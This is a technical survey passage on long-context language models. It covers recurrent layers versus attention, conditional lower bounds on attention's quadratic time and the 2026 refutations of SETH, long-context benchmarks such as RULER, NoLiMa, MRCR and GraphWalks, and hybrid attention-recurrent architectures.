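Recurrent layers have their clearest advantage when a model must maintain a small state for longer than any training sequence. Siems and colleagues trained single-layer models to continue a repeating sound after hearing half a bar of it. At about twice the longest training length, Complex KDA's output had a signal-to-noise ratio of 38.1 decibels, compared with 2.8 for the Transformer, though a GRU did better than both. Jelassi and colleagues also mention that LSTMs, unlike Transformers, generalize easily on a task that requires remembering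 a small value over a long text.

Recurrent layers can even recall better than attention when a text exceeds the training length. Lahoti and colleagues hid a single item in texts of 4,096 tokens, twice the training length. The Transformer never found it, while in the easiest version of the test Gated DeltaNet found it 99.8% of the time and Mamba-3 88.2%. They suspect the Transformer's position encoding caused the failure, so this is weak evidence against attention itself.

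A chain of thought reduces attention's disadvantage in state tracking. If a Transformer writes down the order of the cups after every swap, it only has to look up the latest order and apply the next swap. Wen and colleagues prove that a Transformer can reproduce the answers of any small recurrent model in this way, although it may need many more steps. A chain of thought doesn't give a recurrent model the recall it lacks, so in theory attention's limitation is less serious. However, a recurrent layer that tracks the state internally could still use far fewer tokens.

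So far, better state tracking has hardly affected scores on ordinary language tasks. At 1.3 billion parameters, Complex KDA averaged 54.06% on nine benchmarks and KDA averaged 54.09%. Complex KDA did learn to use negative decays and rotations, mostly in its first layers, but Siems and colleagues don't yet know what for. Better state tracking might help more with code, since a program keeps changing the values of its variables, and Hartl and colleagues attribute xLSTM's lead on code to better state tracking and counting. But when they gave Gated DeltaNet negative eigenvalues, its average score on four programming tests rose only from 0.755 to 0.756. Those models also had softmax attention over the latest 512 tokens, and short programming problems rarely require following a variable further than that.

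## Has it been proved that attention needs quadratic time?

No one has proved that attention needs quadratic time, whereas the limit on recall from a fixed-size state follows from counting alone. For $n$ tokens and a head of size $d$, the queries, keys, values and outputs come to about $4nd$ numbers, so the only obvious lower bound is the time to read and write them. For almost every problem, no one can yet prove a stronger bound. Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that no one has proved that any problem in NP (roughly, those whose solutions are quick to check) needs circuits that grow faster than linearly with the input.

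Researchers have proved only conditional lower bounds. Such a bound shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would give a fast algorithm for a second problem, which people have long tried and failed to speed up. It therefore depends on the assumption that the second problem is hard. For attention, the bounds rule out "truly sub-quadratic" algorithms, whose time grows as $n^{2-\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta>0$, but not an algorithm that takes a hundredth of the usual time or one that takes $n^2/\log n$.

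### Orthogonal vectors and SAT

For attention, the second problem is usually Orthogonal Vectors. The task is to decide, given two lists of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones, whether some vector in the first list has a dot product of zero with some vector in the second. Checking every pair takes on the order of $n^2d$ steps for vectors of length $d$. The Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis is that for every $\delta>0$ there is a constant $c$ such that no algorithm solves the problem in time $n^{2-\delta}$ for vectors of length $c\log n$. The best known algorithm takes time $n^{2-1/O(\log c)}$, so its advantage over checking every pair shrinks as $c$ grows.

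Until October 2026, the main reason to believe this hypothesis was another hypothesis, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns $k$-SAT, where the input is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", each with at most $k$ variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Trying every assignment to $N$ variables takes about $2^N$ steps. Under SETH, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$.

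Ryan Williams showed in 2004 that SETH implies the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. The proof splits the variables into two halves and represents each assignment to either half as a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the half-assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal.

*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) gives a small example with the clauses ($x_1$ or $y_1$), (not $x_1$ or $y_2$) and ($x_2$ or not $y_1$). Setting $x_1$ to false and $x_2$ to true satisfies the last two clauses and leaves only the first unsatisfied, which gives the vector (1, 0, 0). Setting $y_1$ to true and $y_2$ to false gives (0, 1, 1). The dot product of these vectors is zero, so the four values satisfy the formula. If both $y$ values are false instead, their vector is (1, 1,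 0) and the dot product is 1, which is the number of clauses that fail.

A formula with $N$ variables can be turned into two lists of about $2^{N/2}$ vectors each. An algorithm that solved Orthogonal Vectors in time $n^{1.9}$ on lists of $n$ vectors would therefore solve SAT in about $2^{0.95N}$ steps.

### From orthogonal vectors to attention

The next step is to show that one attention head can solve Orthogonal Vectors. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this with a construction. In its simplest case, token $i$ carries the $i$th vector of each list, $a_i$ and $b_i$. Its query is $-a_i$, its key is $b_i$ and its value is 1. One extra token has a key of zeros and a value of 2.

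The score between query $i$ and key $j$ is $-a_i\cdot b_j$, which is 0 if the vectors are orthogonal and −1 or less if they aren't. The extra token always scores 0. Multiplying all scores by a large number $s$ before the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the tokens that score 0. If $a_i$ has no orthogonal partner, the extra token gets that weight and the output is close to 2. If it has one partner, the two tokens share the weight and the output is close to 1.5. More partners bring the output closer to 1. We can therefore find out whether any pair is orthogonal in a single pass over the $n$ outputs, so a truly sub-quadratic algorithm for attention would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis.

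The factor $s$ must be larger than $\ln n$, or many near misses could outweigh the extra token. If a million keys each score −1 and $s=20$, their combined weight is $10^6\times e^{-20}\approx 0.002$, compared with 1 for the extra token. With $s=10$, their combined weight would be about 45, and the output would be close to 1 even without an orthogonal pair.

In this construction every token attends to every other, but the argument also works for a model whose tokens cannot attend to later ones. In that case, the second list's tokens come first, and an extra entry in each key gives the first list's tokens very low scores.

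### Which versions of attention the bounds cover

*On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved the first bounds of this kind. Under SETH, softmax attention needs nearly quadratic time if the head size grows faster than $\log n$, even if each output may be off by a fixed percentage. For softmax attention, the proof doesn't cover additive error, where each output may be off by a fixed amount.

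A year later, *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, by Alman and Song, covered additive error for heads of size proportional to $\log n$ and errors no larger than one over a power of $n$. If the entries of the queries and keys stay well below $\sqrt{\log n}$, an algorithm can compute attention in almost linear time, $n^{1+o(1)}$. Once they reach a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, SETH rules out any truly sub-quadratic algorithm.

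Alman and Song divide each dot product by $d$, so entries of size $B$ give scores of up to $B^2$. The threshold is therefore a score of about $\log n$, which $s$ also had to exceed above. When scores are smaller, no key can stand out from $n$ others, and a low-degree polynomial can replace the exponential. This gives a form of linear attention with many features.

The theorem leaves out constants, so it gives no cutoff for a particular model. But for a head to put half its weight on one token when a million others have equal scores, that token's score has to be about 14 higher than theirs, so a head that looks up a single fact in a long text is on the hard side of the threshold.

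*Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removed the restriction on the entries. The temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a low temperature makes attention more selective. For any fixed head size $d$, the paper's algorithm takes about $n^{2-1/d}$ steps, almost regardless of how large the entries are. The paper also proved that, under SETH, no truly sub-quadratic algorithm exists once the head size grows with $n$, even if it grows so slowly that it is nearly constant.

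*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, November 2026) lowered the exponent to $2-2/(\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1)$, which gives nearly linear time for heads of size 2 or 3 and $n^{4/3}$ for sizes 4 and 5. But heads in real models are much larger. At size 128 and a million tokens, the formulas of Gupta and colleagues and of Huang and Chen give speedups of only 1.1 and 1.5 times, and the logarithmic factors they omit would probably outweigh those gains.

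Saha and colleagues show that sharing work between a model's heads doesn't save time in the worst case. A Transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer needs about $LHn^2$ steps, assuming a version of the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis for triples of vectors. The 8-billion-parameter Llama has 1,024 heads, so in general it would need 1,024 separate attention computations.

### A bound on every sub-quadratic architecture

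Recurrent layers and sparse attention are meant to replace softmax attention, so they don't need to compute it exactly. Josh Alman and Hantao Yu addressed this in 2024 with a lower bound on the time needed for a task instead of a layer. The task, document similarity, is to find the most or least similar pair in a collection of documents. If a vector marks which words a document contains, two documents with no word in common have orthogonal vectors, so finding the least similar pair is at least as hard as Orthogonal Vectors.

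Alman and Yu proved that a Transformer can perform such tasks and that, under the same kind of assumption, no truly sub-quadratic algorithm can. The bound therefore applies to any architecture that runs in truly sub-quadratic time, including those not yet invented. Saha and colleagues say the result shows that no sub-quadratic alternative can capture all pairwise relationships, even up to some approximation.

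The memory limit already constrains models with a fixed-size state. The time bound also applies to models that store the whole text but don't compare every pair of tokens, such as sparse attention with a sub-quadratic indexer. A chain of thought can't get around the bound unless it is so long that the total computation becomes nearly quadratic. Hybrids with a full-attention layer are exempt because they still take quadratic time.

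### The hypotheses that fell in autumn 2026

Most bounds of this type relied on three hypotheses, all of which were refuted in October 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two of them with an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's Claude. One hypothesis was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of $n$ takes quadratic time, and the new algorithm takes $n^{1.9992}$ time. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ points takes cubic time, and the new algorithm takes $n^{2.9995}$ time. According to the paper, the method did not speed up Orthogonal Vectors or SAT.

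Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted SETH. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm solves $k$-SAT for every fixed $k$ in time

$$2^{O\left(N\log\log N/\sqrt{\log N}\right)}$$

apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the formula. For large enough $N$, this is less than $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$ for every $\varepsilon$ below 1.

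The Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis could still be true if SETH is false, because the implication runs only from SETH to the hypothesis. Williams's proof turns formulas into vectors, so a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would speed up SAT. A fast algorithm for SAT would help with Orthogonal Vectors only if someone could turn any two lists of vectors into a suitably small formula with clauses of fixed width. Chukhin notes that the new algorithms are not known to give a faster solution to Orthogonal Vectors.

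The bounds for attention still hold for the same reason. Alman and Song, and Gupta and colleagues, stated their results under SETH, but Huang and Chen point out that the proofs go through Orthogonal Vectors. The part of each proof after the reduction from SAT to Orthogonal Vectors holds under the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. Duman Keles and colleagues also start their reductions from Orthogonal Vectors.

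As of November 2026 the hypothesis was still open, according to Chukhin, but it has lost much of its support. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another assumption that had implied a version of it for longer vectors. One remaining argument comes from SAT with clauses of unlimited width, which the new algorithms do not cover. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that the corresponding hypothesis for this problem is still open. That hypothesis would imply, by the same splitting of variables, that Orthogonal Vectors is hard, though only for vectors longer than $c\log n$. Zhou reaches a similar conclusion from a newly proposed hypothesis about a special family of formulas.

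Some evidence also doesn't depend on a hypothesis. Chukhin proved that fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need nearly $n^2$ gates to solve Orthogonal Vectors when the vectors' length is a large enough power of $\log n$. But Fischer observes that all the recent refutations used algebraic algorithms, and these circuits are very inefficient at algebra, needing an enormous number of gates even to compute parity.

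The hypothesis is still plausible, but less secure than when Alman and Song relied on SETH in 2023. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many researchers had considered one of the problems they sped up to be among the most reliably hard in the field. If Orthogonal Vectors also turned out to be easier than assumed, the reductions to attention would remain correct but would no longer be evidence that attention is hard. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) reports that this has happened to bounds based on the number problem. A faster algorithm for attention would not necessarily follow, because attention could be harder than Orthogonal Vectors.

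### Worst cases and ordinary text

All these bounds concern the worst case, so they only rule out an algorithm that is fast and accurate on every input, including lists of vectors that encode a difficult SAT formula. Ordinary text rarely requires comparing every pair of passages. A question about a contract usually depends on a few clauses, and a sub-quadratic model that finds them can answer correctly even if it would fail on the encoded formula. The model also doesn't have to reproduce attention's outputs as long as it predicts the text equally well, which only tests on real tasks can show.

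Allowing larger errors does not always avoid the quadratic lower bound. Alman and Song's bound assumes errors below one over a power of $n$, which for long texts can be finer than 16-bit arithmetic allows. But in the simple reduction above, every output could be off by 0.2 and the results would still distinguish 2 from 1.5. That reduction needs scores larger than Alman and Song's threshold, so a model with very selective heads can be hard to approximate even roughly.

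The new algorithms don't make anything faster in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's SAT algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, while the observable universe has about $2^{266}$ atoms. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the time, before counting the overhead of the more complicated method. An equally small improvement for attention would disprove the quadratic bound but leave the time needed to read a million tokens almost unchanged.

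## How is long-context ability measured?

Developers advertise a model's context window, the most tokens it accepts, but the model may use only part of that window well. A good test of how much it uses has to depend on distant text and get longer without getting harder in other ways, and few tests meet both requirements.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the cheapest measure, because any text will do and nobody has to write questions. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

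$$\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t\Big)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10.

Perplexity hides failures of recall because it averages over all tokens, and few of them depend on distant text. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on something more than 10,000 tokens back, and a model that cannot recall that passage gives each such token a tenth of the probability it would otherwise get. The model's perplexity rises from 10 to 10.02, a difference too small to notice between two training runs. Arora and colleagues found the same effect at short range when they compared Hyena with attention. To avoid this problem, LongPPL, a variant of perplexity from 2024, counts only the tokens that a model predicts much better with the long text than with a short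 excerpt.

### Long Range Arena

In 2020 researchers had no agreed test for designs meant to replace full attention, and they often chose tasks arbitrarily. *Long Range Arena* (2020) introduced a common set of tasks and compared ten efficient Transformers on them. In ListOps, the input is a nested list of operations on digits, such as [MAX 2 [MIN 8 6] 4], and the answer is a single digit, here 6. In Pathfinder, the model processes a picture one pixel at a time and must detect whether a dashed line joins two dots. The other main tasks are judging film reviews letter by letter, matching pairs of documents, and classifying small photographs.

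*Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) reports scores on these five tasks that average 54.4% for an ordinary Transformer and between 50.7% and 53.5% for three designs with attention that requires less compute. Guessing gives 50% on three of the tasks. S4 became well known for averaging about 80%.

That lead did not carry over to language, where S4 was slightly worse than a Transformer. Each letter or pixel carries little information, so a filter that weights inputs by distance works well on them, and none of the tasks requires looking up many different pairs, as multi-query associative recall does. The models also learned each task from scratch on little data. Ido Amos and colleagues later found that ordinary Transformers came close to S4 when first trained to fill gaps in each task's own inputs. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the models were trained rather than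 what the layers could do.

### Needle in a haystack

Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks the model about that sentence. Repeating this with different text lengths and needle depths gives a grid that shows where the model fails.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) includes a typical needle-in-a-haystack question, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle is a sentence saying that the classmate's best tip was to write every week. The question and needle share most of their important words, so a model can find the answer by matching them. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) notes that a one-sentence needle limits how much evidence a question can draw on, and that a needle unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to find.

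Evidence is mixed on whether models find a needle more easily when it stands out from the haystack. When Chroma hid needles in Paul Graham's essays, models did better if the needle was about a different subject, but in a haystack of scientific papers the subject hardly mattered. All 18 models also did better when the haystack's sentences were in random order, though a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma has no explanation for this.

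When recurrent layers are given needle-in-a-haystack tests, the type of filler can matter more than its length. DeltaNet did far better in repetitive filler than in prose half as long. A perfect score for a new design is therefore weak evidence of long-context ability unless the filler is ordinary text.

### RULER

*RULER* (2024) extends the needle test to 13 tasks of four kinds. The items below are miniature versions.

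| Kind | Tasks | Item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | Many sentences such as "The magic number for Lima is 4821", each with a different name. What is the number for Lima? | 4821 |
| Multi-hop tracing | 1 | X1 = 507, and much later X2 = X1, and later still X3 = X2. Which variables equal 507? | X1, X2, X3 |
| Aggregation | 2 | A long list of words in random order. Which ten occur most often? | Ten words |
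| Question answering | 2 | An ordinary question, with the paragraph that answers it placed among many that don't | A short phrase |

The paper tested 17 models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Almost all the models had perfect scores on the plain needle test but got worse on the other tasks as the text grew. They confused the right item with similar ones, copied passages from the input instead of answering, or answered from general knowledge.

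Eight of RULER's 13 tasks test retrieval, so a model can have a good average and still be poor at tracing or counting. RULER's longest texts are also only about an eighth as long as the million tokens that leading models now accept.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", removes the words that the question and the needle share. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

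This is much harder than the plain needle test. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scores 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while the smaller Qwen3-4B drops from 30.6% to 4.0%. Both models use full attention, so the needle is still in the KV cache when they fail to find it. The paper's method changes how a model encodes token positions depending on the question, and raises Qwen2.5-7B's score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%. So at least part of the weakness is in how the model searches its cache, and a larger memory would not fix that part.

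NoLiMa tests knowledge as well as search, since Chroma counts 72.4% of the benchmark's question-needle pairs as requiring outside facts. A small model may fail because it doesn't know where an opera house is. But that would lower its score at every context length, so the drop in score as the context grows is more informative about long-context ability than the score at any one length.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa's haystacks to a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens, and requires the model to cite the needle as well as answer, so a lucky guess no longer counts as a success. One version adds a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, which should show when a model relies on its memory instead of the text.

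BABILong (2024) tests simple reasoning over several needles, which are short facts scattered through the text of old books. For example, a book might contain "Daniel picked up the apple" and, much later, "Daniel went to the garden". Working out where the apple is takes recall and a little state tracking. However, the facts look nothing like the prose around them. Small recurrent models trained specifically on the task learned to ignore that prose and handled up to 50 million tokens, far more than any general model could. Models can only learn what to ignore when the form of the question is known in advance.

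### MRCR and GraphWalks

Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) places near-copies of the needle in the text. The model reads a long synthetic conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing, often of the same kind, and then has to reproduce one of them exactly. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of returning the second poem about tapirs. The hardest common version has eight such near-copies.

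Matching words finds all eight look-alikes in an MRCR conversation, so the model also has to track their order. The number of look-alikes stays the same as the conversation grows, which makes MRCR a fairly clean test of how length affects performance. But a program generates the items, so developers can produce as many as they like for training, and a high score may partly reflect training on similar items.

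In GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, almost all of the text is relevant. The input is a list of connections between nodes with random names. In the breadth-first version, the model has to find all nodes a given number of steps from a starting node. For example, with the connections a→b, a→c, b→d and c→e, the nodes two steps from a are d and e. In the "parents" version, the model has to find all nodes that point to a given node. The score, F1, combines the share of the correct nodes that the model found with the share of the nodes it listed that were correct.

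Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks text means a larger graph, so length and difficulty rise together. The two versions of the task help separate them. According to the blog Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on parents and 79.4 on breadth-first search at a million tokens. The model could find nearly every connection to a given node at that length, so most of its search errors probably came from chaining many lookups.

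Because random names can't be compressed and the question may concern any node, the counting argument about fixed-size states applies more directly to GraphWalks than to ordinary prose. A purely recurrent model should do especially badly on it.

### Real documents

Questions about real documents are closer to what people want long-context models to do, but testers have less control over what makes the questions hard. LongBench v2 (2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including code repositories and long dialogues. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and a model that scores 50% may have solved only a third of the questions and guessed the rest. Human experts scored 53.7% with a limit of 15 minutes per question, so a model's lead over them would reflect speed as much as understanding.

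*One Thousand and One Pairs* limits guessing differently. Readers of novels wrote pairs of nearly identical statements about the plot, one true and one false, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly.

*HELMET* (2024) combines seven kinds of task, such as summarizing, ranking search results, and answering with citations. It found that needle-style scores poorly predict performance on the other tasks, and that a model's results on one kind of task are often a weak predictor of its results on another. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, similarly found that standard tests had missed a defect in one of its hybrids.

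AA-LCR is a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models independently. It has 100 questions on 30 sets of documents, with about 100,000 tokens in each set. A typical question requires comparing financial figures across several company reports, and the answer doesn't appear in any one of them. Artificial Analysis (2025) reports that human testers answered 40 to 60% of the questions correctly on their first attempt, though every question was solved by at least one tester. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 69%.

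Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* now lists a top score of 88.7%, from Kimi K3, which uses Kimi Delta Attention. Part of the rise may come from version 1.1's corrections to the answer key. With only 100 questions, a score near 89% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so Kimi K3's leads over Step 5 Preview (88.3%) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (86.3%) are too small to mean much.

Two other tests have low scores mainly because the marking is strict. GDP.pdf, from Surge AI, has 100 tasks on professional documents totaling 4,592 pages, or about 46 pages per task. Each task has about 13 criteria, and a model passes only if it meets all of them. The top model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 33.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If a model's successes on different criteria were independent, it would need to meet only about 92% of them to get that score.

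MLCR-AA, a test on long medical records, requires answers to be complete and free of contradictions with the record. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a pass rate of 43.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 96.7% on accuracy alone, while the best score for completeness was 64.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. So the leading models rarely contradict a long record, but they often leave out something that matters. The scores don't show how much of this is due to length, because the test doesn't ask the same questions about shorter records.

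### Effective context length

A model's effective context length on a task is the longest input at which its score still meets a set standard, so it depends heavily on the standard chosen. RULER uses a fixed score of 85.6%, which an older model, Llama-2-7B, achieved at 4,000 tokens. NoLiMa uses 85% of the model's own score on short texts.

The scores of Qwen2.5-7B in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* show the difference. Here the relative standard is 85% of the model's score at 4,000 tokens.

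| Test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | Effective length, at least 85% correct | Effective length, at least 85% of the 4K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question-answering task from RULER | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% | 71.4% | 4K | 32K |
| NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% | – | None | 8K |

The same model thus has an effective length of 32,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens, or none. A relative standard isolates the effect of length, but it also favors weak models. A model that scored 20% at every length would have an unlimited effective context. An absolute standard is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, as long as the test resembles the work they need done.

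### Where the newest models stand

| Test | Input | Best score listed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, 8 look-alikes | 256K to 512K tokens | GPT-6 Astra, 100% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 91.5% |
| MRCR v2, 8 look-alikes | 512K to 1M tokens | GPT-6 Astra, 96.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 73.8% |
| GraphWalks, parents | 1M tokens | Claude Mythos 5, 97.5 | Claude Opus 4.8, 83.3 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | 1M tokens | Claude Mythos 5, 79.4 | Claude Opus 4.8, 68.1 |
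| AA-LCR v1.1 | About 100K tokens | Kimi K3, 88.7% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 86.3% |
| MLCR-AA | Long medical records | Claude Fable 5.2, 43.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 41.7% |
| GDP.pdf | About 46 pages per task | GPT-6 Astra, 33.2% | Claude Fable 5.1, 26.2% |

The MRCR scores come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives none for Claude or Gemini models. The needle test no longer separates leading models, and MRCR barely does. As recently as March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* called MRCR's eight-needle version the most stringent retrieval test available and reported a score of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens. The parents version of GraphWalks is nearly saturated too. Scores on AA-LCR can still rise a little, but it isn't among the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's current index of model ability.

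Models still have plenty of room to improve on tests of breadth-first search, medical records and strictly graded professional documents. These tests require a model to combine many parts of a text, while the saturated tests mostly require it to find one part or make a single pass through the text.

### Does length alone lower accuracy?

Accuracy may fall as a text grows simply because the longer text poses a harder problem. Chroma tried to rule this out in July 2025 by keeping the task the same and adding only irrelevant text. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions.

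Accuracy fell with length in every experiment. It fell faster when the needle resembled the question less, even though the better models answered the same questions well in short texts. Adding a single distractor, such as a tip from a college professor instead of the classmate, lowered accuracy further, and four distractors lowered it more than one did. The needle's position made no notable difference.

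Chroma also used 306 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Each came in two versions, one with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and one with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better with the short version. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4 was given the full history and asked how many days separated two events, it replied that the dates weren't there. Letting models reason before answering improved scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

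Models became unreliable even at copying a list of up to 10,000 words that were identical except for one, such as "apple" repeated with a single "apples". As the list grew, they put the odd word in the wrong place, stopped early or ran on to the output limit, and some produced text unrelated to the list. The output grows with the input, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reading a longer input.

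Chroma makes a database for finding relevant passages, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable. But it released its code, and other researchers have reached the same conclusion. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models got worse at solving problems even when they could recite all the relevant information, and even when the added text was only blank space.

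Newer models still show the effect, though the best show much less of it. GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points on MRCR between the two longest ranges, while GPT-6 Astra lost fewer than four. Both models can store every token, so the improvement suggests that a large part of the decline came from training rather than a fixed limit of attention. But developers can train models for tasks like MRCR, and a model that scores well on it may still lose accuracy on questions that share no words with the answer.

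### Long agent sessions

None of these tests covers a long session in which a model must use its own earlier work. An agent that has spent two days on a program has a history full of similar failed fixes and repeatedly edited files. It must determine which version of each file is current and why it abandoned the others, which requires state tracking as well as recall. Its history will also contain some of its own wrong conclusions, unlike the haystack in a needle test.

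AA-Briefcase, another test by Artificial Analysis, comes fairly close. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated business projects that run for several weeks and include thousands of source files. But Artificial Analysis explains that models complete each task in a separate run, without their earlier submissions, and that later tasks may come with reference files that are the same for every model. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it also means that a model's bad assumption in the first week can't affect its work in the third.

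An agent's memory also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has relied on summarizing the work whenever the context window fills up, and each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an experimental option that lets the model keep notes across windows and search earlier windows. Whether a session succeeds then depends on what the model writes down and looks up, which a test with one fixed input doesn't measure.

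Anthropic made a more direct comparison by having its models play the card game Slay the Spire with and without files for keeping notes. The files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. This suggests that models differ in how well they use their own notes, but the evidence comes from one game and from the models' developer. A broader test could have a model continue from its own files in one run and from reference files in another, with everything else the same. The difference in scores would show how much the model's own files help or harm it compared with the reference files.

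## Do hybrids match full attention?

A hybrid uses full attention in some layers, for recall, and recurrence in the others. The recurrent layers need less computation and can be better at state tracking. In controlled comparisons of models with up to 48 billion parameters, hybrids have usually done at least as well as full attention, and often slightly better. The evidence from larger models conflicts. MiniMax built a hybrid with 456 billion parameters, found it weak at complex reasoning, and returned to full attention. Moonshot AI later released Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters that ranked close behind the best closed models.

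### Choosing how much attention to keep

The main design choice is the ratio of recurrent layers to full-attention layers.

| Model | Year | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers per full-attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | 2024 | Mamba | 7 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 2025 | Lightning Attention | 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | 3 |
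| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | Mamba-2 | About 4 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 2026 | Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | KDA | About 3 |

Zhang and colleagues tested different ratios of linear to full-attention layers for Kimi Linear, using small 16-layer models trained with the same amount of computation. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.65 at 3:1, 5.66 at 1:1 and 5.70 at 7:1. It was higher with full attention in every layer (5.77) and with only one full-attention layer (5.82). On the training data, 3:1 and 7:1 tied at 9.23, so training loss alone would have given no reason to keep the extra attention layers.

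Designers usually space the attention layers evenly, so that recurrent layers can process what one attention layer has retrieved before the next one runs. Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis, has full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one. Some designs share parts between attention layers. Zamba uses one attention block with the same weights at many points in the stack, which saves parameters. YOCO ("you only cache once") computes one set of keys and values and reuses it in all its later layers, which shrinks the cache.

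Jamba, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear alternate whole layers of softmax attention with layers that use a sub-quadratic method. Hymba, from NVIDIA, mixes the two within a layer by giving some heads softmax attention and others an SSM. Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute, also runs attention heads and Mamba-2 heads side by side. In these two models, both kinds of head work on the same input, whereas in alternating designs each layer works on the previous layer's output. Zhang and colleagues chose to alternate whole layers because this made the software simpler and the training more stable. They don't report that it made the model more accurate.

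Several recent hybrids also change the attention layers. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight must go somewhere, and it often ends up on the first token. Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 multiply the attention output by a gate computed from the current token, so the layer can discard the output when it isn't useful.

### Leaving position to the recurrent layers

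The dot product of a given query and key is the same however far apart the two tokens are, so attention needs another source of information about order. Most Transformers use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between the tokens. Training on short texts doesn't cover the angles that long distances produce, so developers have to adjust the encoding and train the model further to extend its context window.

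A recurrent layer is sensitive to token order because each update acts on the state that earlier tokens left, and decay gives recent tokens more weight. In a hybrid, the vectors that reach an attention layer therefore already carry some information about position. Kimi Linear relies on this and uses no position encoding in its attention layers.

Zhang and colleagues compared two hybrids that were identical except that only one used RoPE. The two scored similarly on short texts, but on eight long-context tests the version without RoPE averaged 54.5 and the version with it averaged 51.8. The researchers suspect that RoPE made the attention layers concentrate too much on nearby tokens, which the recurrent layers were already handling.

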